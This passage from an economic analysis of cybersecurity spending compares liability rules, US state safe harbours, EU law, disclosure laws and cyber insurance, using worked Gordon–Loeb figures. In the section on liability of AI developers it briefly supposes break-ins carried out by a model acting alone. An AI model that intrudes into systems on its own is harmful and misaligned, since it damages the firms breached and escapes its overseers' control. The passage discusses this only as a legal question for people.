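Under the Hand test, properly applied, leaving a known flaw unfixed is careless only if fixing that particular flaw was worth the money. At the earlier price of $100,000 a year for 20 more fixes a month, each fix costs about $417. Once the example firm has bought backups, monitoring and the rest of its $675,000 package, one more fix saves the firm about $96 and others about the same, so leaving a low-ranked flaw alone is not careless.

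The firm may need to prove this later, so it should keep the ranking, the reasons behind it and the cost of a fix in the same file as the list. CISA's table of patching deadlines helps, because a firm that follows it can point to a public rule that allows some flaws to wait for the next upgrade. The firm cannot use this file to excuse leaving a flaw open on an internet-facing server once CISA has listed the flaw as exploited.

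### What each rule makes the firm spend

Suppose again that the firm must pay half of the $20 million harm to others. Its stake in a breach rises from $20 million to $30 million, and the Gordon–Loeb formula gives

z = (√(0.00001 × 0.3 × 30,000,000) − 1) / 0.00001 ≈ $849,000

A firm that pays for half the harm would spend $848,000, which is $174,000 more than it would spend to protect only itself and $147,000 less than the $995,000 that would be best for society. Paying half the harm achieves most of what paying all of it would, since society's yearly loss from underspending falls from $133,000 to $23,000. The remaining loss is small because the last dollars before the best budget save only slightly more than they cost.

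Half is an assumption, but full payment would be unusual. Some victims never learn which firm lost their data, and *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches* (2024) notes that monetary damage can be hard to prove after a breach. US courts have also disagreed about who may sue. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Vaaler and Greenwood, 2023) reports that a federal appeals court in Washington ruled in 2017 that customers could sue because thieves had taken their sensitive data, whereas one in Boston had taken a contrary view in 2012.

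The table compares the liability rules a lawmaker could choose. Under strict liability, the firm pays for a breach whether or not it was careless. Under negligence, it pays only if it spent less on security than the court thinks it should have.

| Rule | Firm's best added spending | Breach probability that remains | Yearly loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $675,000 | 3.9% | $133,000 |
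| Disclosure that costs the firm $2 million in sales, which rivals pick up | $712,000 | 3.7% | $99,000 |
| Strict liability, firm pays half the harm | $849,000 | 3.2% | $23,000 |
| Strict liability, firm pays all the harm | $995,000 | 2.7% | $0 |
| Negligence, required spending $995,000, firm pays half if careless | $995,000 | 2.7% | $0 |
| Negligence, required spending $1.7 million, firm pays all if careless | $1,700,000 | 1.7% | $276,000 |
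| Safe harbour for a programme that costs less than $675,000 | $675,000 | 3.9% | $133,000 |

A negligence rule works well even when victims recover only part of their losses, because a firm that meets the standard pays them nothing. Meeting a $995,000 standard costs the example firm $1.54 million a year, including its own expected losses. Ignoring the standard would cost $1.80 million if the firm had to pay half the harm. The firm saves money by complying as long as it expects to pay more than about $2.5 million after a breach, an eighth of the harm.

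A court has to set the standard, and AI makes it easy to set too high. The run that found OpenBSD's old flaw cost under $50, but it was part of a search that cost nearly $20,000. A court that compares the harm from a breach with the $50 will find almost every breached firm careless. If such hindsight pushes the standard to $1.7 million, the example firm will still meet it, and society will lose twice as much as it would with no liability. If the standard exceeds about $1.8 million, the firm does better to ignore it, spend $995,000 and pay the damages.

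Strict liability doesn't require a court to set a standard of care, and it also affects decisions that a court would struggle to review, such as how many systems the firm lets its AI tools control. The incentive is too weak when victims collect only part of what they lost, but a court can correct that by raising the damages in the cases that succeed. If half of the harm never leads to a payment, doubling the damages for the other half brings the firm's best budget back to $995,000. Punitive damages can provide this increase, although judges award them for especially bad conduct, not to make up for victims who never sued.

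A safe harbour protects a firm from some or all liability if it runs an approved security programme. If the programme costs less than the firm would spend anyway, the firm has no reason to spend more than $675,000. If the firm must spend $995,000 on real protection to qualify, the result is the same as under a well-set negligence rule. Escaping liability for half the harm would save the example firm $348,000 a year, so it would pay up to that much each year even for a certificate that did not improve its security.

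### Firms too poor to pay

No liability rule can make a firm pay more than it has. Suppose a breach would cost a firm $20 million in its own losses, and the firm would go bankrupt if it lost more than $25 million. It will then treat a breach as a loss of at most $25 million, however much harm the breach does to others. The table shows the example firm's best security budget at different limits on what it can lose, when the full harm to others is $20 million.

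| Most the firm can lose | Best spending under strict liability | Best spending under negligence, required spending $995,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million or more | $995,000 | $995,000 |
| $30 million | $849,000 | $995,000 |
| $25 million | $766,000 | $995,000 |
| $22 million | $712,000 | $712,000 |
| $15 million | $571,000 | $571,000 |

Negligence works better for firms of moderate wealth, because even a modest payment is worth avoiding if the firm can avoid all of it. Neither rule works for the poorest firms. The firm in the last row has too little wealth to cover even its own $20 million loss, so its lenders and unpaid suppliers bear part of it, and the firm spends less than the $675,000 it would choose if it could pay.

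If Murphy and Stone are right that AI will send attackers to small firms they used to ignore, more of the harm will come from firms too poor for the threat of damages to influence. Lawmakers would then have to either require a minimum security standard or liability insurance before any breach, or hold a firm that can pay liable for one that can't. The firm that can pay could be a large customer that gives a small supplier access to its network.

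### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Liability does the most good when it falls on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. For a flaw in widely sold software, that is usually the software maker. Suppose a program has 1,000 business customers. The maker can use AI to search it for flaws for $20,000 and write a patch for perhaps $8,000. If each customer paid for its own $20,000 search, they would spend $20 million in total, and without the source code they couldn't fix the flaws they found.

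Software makers seldom pay for the harm their flaws cause because their licences usually disclaim liability. Many proposed reforms would make them pay for flaws that attackers exploit but not for other mistakes in software. Musser (2025), in *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, argues against this distinction, partly because it is technically ambiguous. AI strengthens that objection because a mistake that looks harmless at release may become harmful later, as Anthropic's June test on Windows flaws suggested.

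Musser would instead limit recovery to parties with something close to a direct relationship with the developer. The example firm could then sue a developer whose product let attackers in, but the firm's own customers probably couldn't. The developer would still have a strong reason to search its code for flaws, since its business customers' losses alone can be large. The example firm or its customers would bear the rest of the harm.

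Only the firm that uses the software can install the patch, take an old server off the internet, test its backups or limit what its AI tools can reach. Holding software makers liable for all the harm would therefore weaken the firm's incentive to take these precautions, including cheap ones such as patching the one server that Equifax missed.

The AI developer can refuse to help attackers only on its own service. Downloadable models are only about half a year behind the best, so liability for companies that sell access to a model would delay attackers' access to each improvement by perhaps six months. The delay would be longer if liability also covered companies that publish weights, such as Moonshot, but a US court may have trouble collecting damages from a Chinese company.

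Even with the best budget, the rise in v costs the example firm about $655,000 a year, so delaying the whole rise by six months would save it up to about $330,000. Many other firms would also gain. But developers who feared lawsuits would probably tighten filters that already hinder firms testing their own defences.

Legal scholars disagree about which liability rule should apply to AI developers. Tech Policy Press' 2026 essay *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* proposes strict liability, which US courts already apply to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, prefers negligence but wants courts to extend it. One extension would let victims sue when a model causes economic or emotional injury by behaving much as a serious human wrongdoer would. Another would borrow the "malfunction" doctrine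 from product liability, which lets a victim rely on the failure itself without identifying the defect that caused it.

Both proposals are better suited to break-ins by a model acting alone than to break-ins by a criminal using a model. When a criminal uses the model, the developer can argue that the criminal caused the harm, and the victim has to show that the developer should have foreseen and blocked the misuse.

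### European law

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to companies that make hardware and software for the EU market, and puts no duties on a firm that only uses their products. Its reporting rules took effect on 11 September 2026 (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). Makers must report severe incidents, and flaws in their products that attackers are using, with the first report due within 24 hours. The other main duties, including secure design and the handling of flaws, apply from 11 December 2027 (Jones Day, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026).

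The reporting duty also covers old products, including those the maker no longer supports, but only for problems the maker knows about. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that the act doesn't require makers to search their past products for problems. This gives makers some incentive not to monitor old products, since they must report any attacks they find. The act partly offsets this incentive, because a flaw that the maker patches before anyone exploits it doesn't count as actively exploited, according to TechTarget. Makers can therefore avoid having to report flaws by finding them early and fixing them quickly.

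Skadden's *Get Ready* (2026) expects the reporting duty to put more pressure on companies to fix flaws and tell customers about them. For a firm that buys software, this means more warnings and probably more urgent patches.

The new Product Liability Directive matters more for damages. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, it covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, a date the EU recently corrected, and member states have until 9 December to write it into national law. Makers are liable for defective products regardless of fault. Products now include software and AI, and damages can include psychological harm, according to Inside Privacy. Missing security updates can make a product defective, and the maker remains liable even if a hacker contributed to the harm.

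Only individuals can claim under the *EU Product Liability Directive* (2024). If a flaw in bought software causes the example firm's $20 million loss, the firm still has to rely on its contract with the maker or on national fault rules, which the directive leaves in place. If the firm sells software to consumers, it faces strict liability itself, and its position moves from the first row of the table of rules towards the third or fourth.

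The new rules will take effect at different times in different countries. In June 2026 many member states had made little progress on their national laws, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*. A directive generally doesn't bind private companies until a country has passed its own law, so victims in late countries will have to use the old rules in the meantime.

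### Safe harbours in US states

Several US states, by contrast, have reduced liability for firms with approved security programmes. Ohio was the first, in 2018, according to ZwillGen's *Ohio Provides Breach Litigation Safe Harbor to Businesses* (2018). National Law Review lists Oklahoma among the newest, with a law effective from 1 January 2026. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Provides Small Businesses with Limited Immunity for Some Data Breaches* compares several of these laws, and Crowell & Moring's *Reducing Your Exposure* covers Nebraska's.

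| State | What a qualifying firm gets | Effect on the $10 million that the example firm expects to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio | A defence against tort claims over a breach | Removes most of it |
| Utah | The same, extended to some other claims | Removes most of it |
| Tennessee and Nebraska | Protection from class actions, in Tennessee only if the firm was not grossly negligent | Removes much of it, since few people sue alone over a small loss |
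| Connecticut | Usually no punitive damages | Leaves ordinary damages |
| Texas, firms with fewer than 250 employees | No punitive damages | Leaves ordinary damages |

The third column is an estimate from the wording of the laws. To qualify in Ohio, a firm needs a written programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised security framework. If the estimate is right, a firm that qualifies should cut its added spending from $849,000 back to about $675,000, unless the programme requires more. Much of the cost of conforming may be for work the firm would do anyway.

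The campaign group Privacy Rights Clearinghouse objected in *New Ohio Law Leaves Residents Unprotected* that Ohio's law lets companies avoid compensating victims and encourages a race to the bottom. The first objection is right, since the law shifts losses to victims. Whether the law encourages a race to the bottom depends on how demanding the frameworks are and how fast they change. A framework written when attackers needed weeks to build an exploit could protect a firm that patches monthly from liability, even though exploits now arrive within days.

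Iowa's 2023 law sets the standard in dollars. According to Quinn Emanuel, a firm can use the defence only if its programme costs at least as much as its "most recently calculated maximum probable loss". If that means expected loss, the timing of the calculation matters a great deal. Before any added spending, the example firm's expected loss is nearly nine times its best budget of $726,000. After it spends that amount, its expected loss is also $726,000, so it would qualify even without counting the security it already had. Because the firm does the calculation, a low estimate of its risk makes the defence easier to get.

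Workplace Privacy Report's *Texas Enacts Liability Shield from Punitive Damages for Certain Small Businesses* (2025) reports that Governor Greg Abbott signed the Texas shield on 20 June 2025. It is the weakest of these shields, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon, because it removes only punitive damages and only for small firms. It therefore harms spending incentives less than the others in the table, although punitive damages are also the tool that could make up for the missing claims of victims who never sue.

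### US disclosure rules

Every US state requires firms to tell people when someone may have taken their personal data. Listed companies must also tell investors about a cyber incident within four business days of deciding it is material. In May 2025, five banking associations asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to rescind that rule, according to LexBlog. Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins’ SEC* (2026) reports that lawyers were still preparing clients for continued SEC scrutiny in January 2026.

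A wider federal duty to report incidents is close but behind schedule. The rule implementing the 2022 Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act will give operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a substantial incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. In July CISA expected to finish the rule by September (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026), but on 10 November the rule was still awaiting White House review (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026).

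### What disclosure laws have achieved

Disclosure laws are the only rules discussed here whose effects have been measured substantially, because US states adopted them at different times between 2003 and 2018. The measured effects are modest. In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 and found that the laws cut identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. Breaches caused at most 35% of known identity theft, so the laws reduced the total by about 2% or less.

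In an earlier draft, Romanosky and colleagues describe two ways the laws could reduce identity theft. People who receive a notice can freeze their credit or watch their accounts, and firms that fear the cost and publicity of a notice can improve their security. Only the second would change a security budget, and a fall in identity theft doesn't show which of the two happened. They also warn against using breach counts to tell them apart, because a law that forces firms to report breaches raises the count.

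Vaaler and Greenwood found no drop in the number or size of breaches from 2005 to 2019, even under laws that let individuals sue. Identity theft fell up to 2010, but not over the whole period. Better reporting may hide some real improvement in breaches, but the fading effect on identity theft is harder to explain away.

The effect of breach notification laws seems to depend on their provisions. Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, found that basic notices to consumers had little effect, as did a right to sue. Laws that also made firms notify state regulators reduced reports of identity theft by about 10%. Laws that required notices even for low-risk breaches raised such reports by about 4%, possibly because people who receive many pointless warnings stop reading them. The finding on regulators is encouraging for the EU's and CISA's rules, which require firms to report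 to an authority, although neither mainly targets identity theft.

The most direct evidence on spending comes from Murciano-Goroff's *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment* (2019). He used archived web pages to see which version of server software 213,810 US companies ran each month. To test California's 2002 disclosure law, the first in the country, he compared firms inside and outside the state. He chose firms with local customers, such as restaurants, shops and care homes, so that the law was unlikely to affect those outside California.

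After the law, Californian firms that used the Apache server ran software about ten days newer than they otherwise would have, an improvement of 1.7% to 2.7% on the average age of 19 months. Among firms with more than 250 employees, the improvement was 6.6% to 7.9%. Firms that used Microsoft's server showed no clear change, though the data on them are cruder.

In his data, older software was associated with more hacking. For a busy health-care website, the predicted chance of a publicised hack in a year was about 1.0% with month-old software and 1.4% with year-old software. By the same estimate, the average Californian firm's improvement would have lowered its odds of a hack by less than half a percent. The age of a web server is only one sign of security spending, so the law may have had effects he couldn't observe.

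The weak response makes sense if publicity costs firms little. Hydari, Liang and Telang, in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024), found no evidence that breached firms lose revenue because of disclosure. If that is right, the $2 million of lost sales in the table of rules is too high for many firms, and disclosure alone leaves their best budget close to $675,000. News about software flaws may not affect firms much either. Murciano-Goroff, Greenstein and Zhuo found that firms don't rush to install an update when they are told it fixes a severe flaw, though many did update in 2002 after the surprise announcement of an Apache bug.

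Firms respond more clearly when the law exempts them from a duty for taking a specific precaution. Murciano-Goroff cites a study by Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker, who found that firms invested more in encryption in states that excused them from sending breach notices if the lost data were encrypted. Encryption limits the harm from a stolen laptop or database, but it does little against an intruder who has taken over an employee's account and can read whatever that employee can.

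## How cyber insurance changes what the firm should spend

Liability law makes the example firm count harm it would otherwise leave out of its budget. Insurance can have the opposite effect, because an insurer that pays most of the $20 million leaves the firm with much less to gain from preventing a breach. Economists call the resulting tendency to take less care moral hazard. An insurer can counter it by charging careful firms less, and the insured firm's best security budget depends mostly on how well the insurer does this.

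### When insurance replaces protection

The economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker worked out both effects in 1972, for insurance in general. The blog Healthcare Economist gives their condition for how much an uninsured person should spend on lowering p, the probability of a loss:

−p′ × (U₁ − U₀) = (1 − p) × U₁′ + p × U₀′

U₁ is how well off the person is in a year without the loss, and U₀ is the same for a year with it. U₁′ and U₀′ are the value of one more dollar in each kind of year. The left side is the gain from making the loss less likely, and the right side is how much worse off the person is from having a dollar less in either kind of year. For a firm that values every dollar equally, U₁ − U₀ is L and the right side is 1, which gives Gordon and Loeb's condition again.

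Insurance narrows the gap between the firm's finances in a year with a breach and a year without one, so the firm gains less from preventing a breach. But if the insurer can observe the firm's protection and price it into the policy, each dollar spent on protection also makes cover cheaper. At a fair price, a policy that leaves the firm one dollar better off after a breach costs it p/(1 − p) dollars in a year without one, where p is the probability of a breach. That is 43 cents when p is 30% and 4 cents when p is 3.9%.

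Suppose the example firm insures 80% of its loss. If the premium ignores its controls, the firm counts only the remaining $4 million, and the Gordon–Loeb formula gives

z = (√(0.00001 × 0.3 × 4,000,000) − 1) / 0.00001 ≈ $246,000

instead of the $675,000 it should spend without insurance. If the premium equals expected claims and falls with every dollar of protection, the firm still pays for the whole expected loss, a fifth of it directly and the rest through the premium. Its best budget is then $675,000 again.

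A firm that cuts its security budget to $246,000 gains only until the insurer raises its premium. An insurer that had assumed a budget of $675,000 would have charged a premium of $620,000 but would now expect claims of $1.39 million. The firm would be $237,000 a year better off and the insurer $766,000 worse off. Once the insurer raises the premium to match expected claims, the firm's total cost is $529,000 a year higher than if it had no insurance.

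Most insurers can see only part of a firm's protection. The table shows the firm's best security budget when the premium reflects only some of the protection each dollar buys, assuming the premium covers the claims on average.

| Share of each dollar's effect that the premium reflects | Best added spending | Breach probability that remains | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $246,000 | 8.7% | $1.98 million |
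| 25% | $390,000 | 6.1% | $1.61 million |
| 50% | $500,000 | 5.0% | $1.50 million |
| 75% | $593,000 | 4.3% | $1.46 million |
| 100% | $675,000 | 3.9% | $1.45 million |

Even a rough link between the premium and the firm's protection removes most of the waste. With a 50% link, the firm's total cost is only $51,000 a year above the minimum.

Insurance can also push spending above the uninsured level. *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance* argues that firms spend more on protection when insurers can observe it perfectly. In the example, this happens if the insurer adds a margin to expected claims. If the premium is always twice the expected claims, preventing a dollar of expected claims saves the firm two dollars of premium, and the best budget rises to $939,000. A firm would accept such a premium only if it could not survive an uninsured breach.

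Spending that reduces the size of a loss, which Ehrlich and Becker called self-insurance, is different because their theory treats it as a substitute for market insurance. Pannequin, Corcos and Montmarquette (2016) describe this result as fundamental to risk management. The example firm's offline backups are self-insurance. They save the firm about $327,000 a year once it has bought the rest of its package. If an insurer pays 80% of the cost of a breach and ignores the backups when it sets the premium, the firm keeps only $65,000 of that saving and should stop paying $100,000 for the backups. An insurer therefore has good reason to require them in the contract.

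### What underwriters check

Underwriters, who decide whom to insure and at what price, used to rely on questionnaires, which measure a company's security effort poorly. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) gives the example of a question about annual IT security spending. Companies often approve one IT budget for the whole organisation, so the person filling in the form can't separate out the security part. Insurers also can't easily turn the other answers into an expected loss.

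Insurers now also scan an applicant's internet-facing systems, check outside security ratings and talk to the security staff of larger clients, according to Currat and colleagues. Many require multi-factor logins, software that detects intruders on each machine, segmented networks and tested backups. Firms that can also show they supervise their suppliers may get broader cover or a lower price, while those that can't may face exclusions. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre notes that some British insurers give discounts to firms with a recognised security certificate.

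However, Currat and colleagues' interviews suggested that policyholders gain little from improving their security beyond a certain threshold. The market therefore seems to fall somewhere between the two cases worked out for the example firm, with a required minimum level of security and a nearly flat price above it.

An insurer's minimum security requirements can move a firm much of the way toward its optimal spending. Of the example firm's five planned purchases, an insurer would probably require the backups, the monitoring and internal walls, and the stronger logins, which together cost $475,000. According to the formula, a firm that spends exactly that has a 5.2% breach probability and a total cost about $69,000 a year above the lowest possible. It would skip ranking flaws, and retiring old software while limiting what its AI tools can reach. Those two purchases address faster exploits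 and the firm's own AI most directly, so if the insurer designed its requirements around the ransomware of 2021, the extra cost is probably more than $69,000 a year in practice.

Better observation could let insurers raise the minimum security they require or lower premiums for firms that exceed it. Currat and colleagues cite an estimate that a professional penetration test costs between $20,000 and $120,000, and that AI could bring the price of an automated equivalent close to zero. Insurers could then test every applicant instead of relying on self-assessments, and repeat the test during the year, since a form completed in January is poor evidence of how quickly a firm will patch in June.

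### Whether required controls reduce claims

Insurers believe that the security controls they require and the advice they give reduce losses, and some evidence supports this. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI, reports that the best quarter of cyber insurers have consistently had loss ratios (claims as a share of premiums) more than 20% below the market's. During the ransomware surge, the gap between the best and worst quarters widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020. The paper argues that accurate pricing alone can't explain such differences, so choosing customers carefully, requiring controls and advising on security must also help.

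That is indirect evidence. Even if all insurers were equally skilled, some would be in the best quarter by luck, and luck makes a bigger difference when claims are heavy. A low loss ratio can also come from high premiums or from turning away risky customers. Turning them away helps the insurer but doesn't reduce the total number of breaches.

The average claim from large companies has become more expensive, partly because of lost business and privacy lawsuits. But Currat and colleagues report that the frequency of claims is stable or falling in some parts of the market, and they credit better security among insured firms. Firms that meet an insurer's requirements may have been more careful to begin with, though, so measuring a control's effect requires comparing claims from otherwise similar firms with and without it. CISA has been working with academics to match loss data to controls.

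Scholars have mostly doubted that cyber insurance reduces harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* acknowledges this and gives one reason specific to crime, that insurance can encourage criminals. Ebel and Mitra's model implies that attackers also become harder to deter if insured victims pay larger ransoms. It is unclear whether insured firms do pay more. Currat and colleagues cite the insurer Coalition, which found that a record 86% of affected businesses refused to pay, but also a survey by the security company Semperis, which found that payment rates were increasing.

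### Falling prices and a tenfold warning

If AI tripled the example firm's breach probability and the firm kept its security spending at $347,000, expected claims on its 80% policy would also triple, from $358,000 to $1.07 million. Actual premiums, however, have been falling. Howden Re estimates that risk-adjusted prices will fall 5.4% in 2026, after falling 8.2% in 2025 and 7.3% in 2024. Together, these declines would make cover about a fifth cheaper in 2026 than in 2023.

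Jamie Dimon, who runs JPMorgan Chase, described a far larger increase in risk than the one in the example. In a Bloomberg interview in October, he said cyber risk had risen tenfold after Mythos, according to The News International's *Jamie Dimon warns Anthropic Mythos sent AI cyber risk up ‘10-fold’* (2026). Sellers (2026), in *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold*, noted the same day that insurers' rates didn't yet reflect his warnings.

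Dimon appears to have meant only the cyber risk that comes from AI. If AI had accounted for 2.2 points of the example firm's old 10%, a tenfold rise in that part alone would bring v to 30%. If he meant that all cyber risk had risen tenfold, the average number of serious breaches would go from 0.105 to 1.05 a year and v to 65%, which would justify a budget of about $1.04 million. He gave no method, so the remark is better evidence of how worried a large bank is than of how much the risk has risen.

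Competition explains much of the fall in prices. Howden Re's *Cygenesis* (2026) describes how insurers prepared to sell more cover in 2023 and 2024 because they expected large companies to buy higher limits, small ones to start buying, and the market outside the US to expand. Demand grew less than they had hoped. Insurers' 2024 plans implied that the US share of the market would fall to 53.7% by 2030, but it is now on course for 65.4%. Insurers have used their spare capacity to compete for the same customers.

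The pattern of price cuts supports this explanation. Firms that switch insurers have had larger reductions than those that renew, although switching doesn't make a firm safer. Prices have dropped most for large companies, where new insurers have crowded into the upper layers of cover. Since the start of 2024 they have fallen 9.7% in the US and 24.5% elsewhere, and Howden Re attributes the larger fall to competition in markets with fewer buyers and fewer losses. Prices were also falling before Mythos Preview existed, so the decline can't reflect insurers' assessment of it.

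Reinsurance has also become cheaper for cyber insurers because there has been no major cyber catastrophe for several years. Those quiet years are weak evidence that the risk is low. Howden Re estimates from its modelling that cyber losses would match the worst recent US hurricane years, relative to the size of each market, about once every 10 to 18 years. An event that happens once every 15 years on average has an 81% chance of not happening in a given three-year period.

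Premiums may have fallen partly because required controls have made insured firms harder to breach. An uninsured firm can't assume that it has become harder to breach too. The US insurance commissioners' association, cited by Currat and colleagues, named better controls and the normal price cycle as possible reasons why US premiums fell in 2024.

Insurers may also be slow to recognize their losses, because lawsuits over stolen data can take years to turn into claims. A bad year may therefore look profitable for some time. Howden Re compares this with insurance for company directors, where claims and expenses averaged 170% of premiums over five years before prices began to rise. Similarly, when ransomware spread during the pandemic, cyber insurers raised premiums sharply after the claims came in.

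Insurers' chief executives disagree about the threat from AI. Jim Williamson of Everest said that the media "tends to blow this stuff up" and argued that defenders have the advantage (Sclafane 2026, *Mythos Myths*). Evan Greenberg of Chubb told investors that the "arms race is on" (Hemenway 2026, *'The Arms Race Is On'*). Williamson's view deserves some weight because an insurer could sell more cover by frightening people, but he also has reason to reassure shareholders about policies that Everest has already sold. His argument fits the lack of a surge in exploitation described earlier, but it fits badly with the shrinking time between a flaw's publication and its use.

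Competition is the best supported of these explanations and is compatible with any of the others. The slower fall in prices in 2026 could be an early sign that insurers are reconsidering, or could just mean that prices are close to the lowest level insurers will accept.

### One flaw and a thousand claims

Insurers worry less about the average breach than about accumulation risk, the risk that one event causes claims on many policies. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers like the example firm, each with a 3.9% breach probability and $16 million of cover. It expects about 39 breaches a year and $620 million in claims. If the breaches are independent, the number will rarely fall outside 27 to 51.

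Now suppose that one percentage point of the 3.9% comes from a shared event, such as a flaw in software that all the customers use. The event has a 2% chance of happening in a year and breaches half of the customers when it does. The average number of breaches is unchanged, but in a year when the event happens, the insurer faces about 529 breaches and $8.5 billion of claims, nearly fourteen times the expected annual amount.

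AI could make such years more likely if attackers use it to exploit one widespread flaw at thousands of firms before they can patch. It could also make them rarer if defenders remove the flaws in common software first. Currat and colleagues do not settle which is more likely. They note that insurers pass between half and three-quarters of their cyber premiums on to reinsurers, which insure the insurers, and that the ten largest reinsurers hold about 87% of that business, by Howden Re's count. If a few of them cut back after one bad event, prices could rise everywhere.

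Insurers cap or exclude the losses most likely to hit many customers at once. Policies often exclude failures of power grids and undersea cables, and Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, requires its members to address state-backed attacks explicitly in their policies. Courts have not yet tested some of this wording. Chubb has special terms for widespread events and for flaws that a customer neglected to patch. The biggest policies are also smaller than the biggest losses. Currat and colleagues mention an informal estimate that a large company can buy at most about $750 million of cover, while UnitedHealth Group put the cost of the 2024 attack on it at $2.87 billion. The theft of about $6.3 billion from Binance in October 2026 was more than eight times that limit, and because the FBI blamed a North Korean group, an insurer might have had grounds to refuse even the first $750 million.

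These limits usually raise the amount a firm should spend on security. If a quarter of the example firm's possible breaches fall under an exclusion, a policy sold as covering 80% of the loss covers 60% on average. When the premium doesn't depend on the firm's controls, this lower coverage raises the optimal budget from $246,000 to about $390,000.

### Policies that exclude AI, and policies that say nothing

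Exclusions aimed at AI are newer. In September the research organisation RAND published *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, by Sasha Romanosky, whose work on disclosure laws appeared earlier, and Celine Robinson. They read the policy forms that US insurers file with regulators. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings*, describes three groups:

- Some insurers exclude AI losses. Verisk, which writes standard forms for the industry, introduced optional exclusions in January 2026 for injury and damage caused by generative AI, and RAND has no data on how many insurers use them. The insurer Berkley filed a much broader one for specialty policies that reaches a company's use of AI, its suppliers' use and even its public statements about AI.
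- Some insurers cover AI losses explicitly. Coalition covers security failures related to AI and payments made because of deepfakes, and Munich Re insures firms against faulty output from their models.
- Most have said nothing. RAND inferred this group by elimination. Its customers may well have cover, but they are more likely to have to argue for it.

More than 60 insurance groups have filed AI exclusions, though not all use them, according to Phillips (2026) in *Viewpoint*. He warns that a broad exclusion could let an insurer contest a claim merely because an AI tool was involved, even if human error caused most of the damage. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, expects broad exclusions to cause "real confusion and uncertainty", according to Saini (2026) in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*.

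*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that insurers are regulating AI by withdrawing when they should be setting standards that would make it insurable. Abraham and Sharkey's *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) instead predicts that worries about AI coverage will prove exaggerated, because existing liability policies already cover much of the risk without mentioning it, and explicit AI cover will grow as cyber cover did. That may be right in the long run, but a firm that is breached next year will depend on the wording of its current policy.

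The effect of an AI exclusion on a security budget depends mainly on whether it applies only to the firm's own AI or also to an attacker's. The example firm's AI tools account for 0.4 of its 4.2 openings, so excluding only those tools removes about a tenth of its cover. Excluding any loss in which AI played a part could remove nearly all of it, since a lawyer could argue that most intruders now use AI somewhere. The firm would then have paid a premium and should still spend about $675,000 on security. Most cyber policies did not exclude AI when Currat and colleagues wrote in June, and the exclusions filed so far mainly concern other kinds of insurance. A buyer can ask the insurer to confirm in the policy that it covers attacks carried out with AI.

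Insurers can also end up covering cyber risks for which they collected no premium. This happened with NotPetya, when they paid about 85% of the insured losses under property policies that neither included nor excluded cyberattacks. RAND lists several ways AI could make this happen again on a larger scale, including attacks that work on many AI systems at once and the failure of one model that thousands of firms depend on.

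### How much of the loss is insured

The cyber insurance market is small. Currat and colleagues estimate that insurance covers only about 1% of the world's cyber losses. That figure depends on loss estimates that differ by a factor of ten, but the true share can't be much higher. Insurers collected $15.3 billion in cyber premiums in 2024, and even if they spent all of it on claims, they would cover only 1.5% of the lowest loss estimate, $1 trillion.

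In North America and Europe, 60% to 70% of large companies buy cyber insurance, compared with 10% to 20% of small and medium-sized ones. In a 2024 Munich Re survey, a third of respondents gave price as a reason for not buying cyber insurance, and 26% hadn't known it existed.

Moral hazard can't explain why firms in general spend too little, because most of the loss is uninsured. This also limits what lawmakers can expect from underwriters. Compulsory insurance could influence firms too poor to be deterred by the threat of damages, as long as the insurer checks their controls. If every small firm paid the same premium, compulsory insurance would compensate victims but weaken the firms' reason to protect themselves.

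### Which price to believe

A firm learns almost nothing about its own breach probability from the average market price of cyber insurance. If the example firm had no other evidence and took the 5.4% fall in that price as a fall in its own risk, it would estimate v at 9.5% and spend $335,000 on security. If v were actually 30%, that mistake would cost it about $265,000 a year.

The difference between two quotes is much more informative. The firm can ask one insurer to price the same cover on the same day, with and without a particular control. Competition and reinsurance costs affect both quotes about equally, so most of the difference is the insurer's estimate of what the control is worth. Raising protection from the required $475,000 to the full $675,000 would lower expected claims by about $215,000 a year and the firm's own share of losses by about $54,000. If the insurer takes at least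 $146,000 off the premium, the two savings cover the extra $200,000 and the insured firm should buy the rest of the package. If the insurer offers no discount, it either can't see the improvement or doesn't believe in it, and the firm should ask which.

An insurer's requirements and exclusions are also evidence of which attacks cause losses. An insurer that refuses to cover firms without multi-factor logins has probably paid many claims over stolen passwords, and one that adds terms about unpatched flaws expects claims over those. This evidence comes from past claims, so it will lag behind new kinds of attack.

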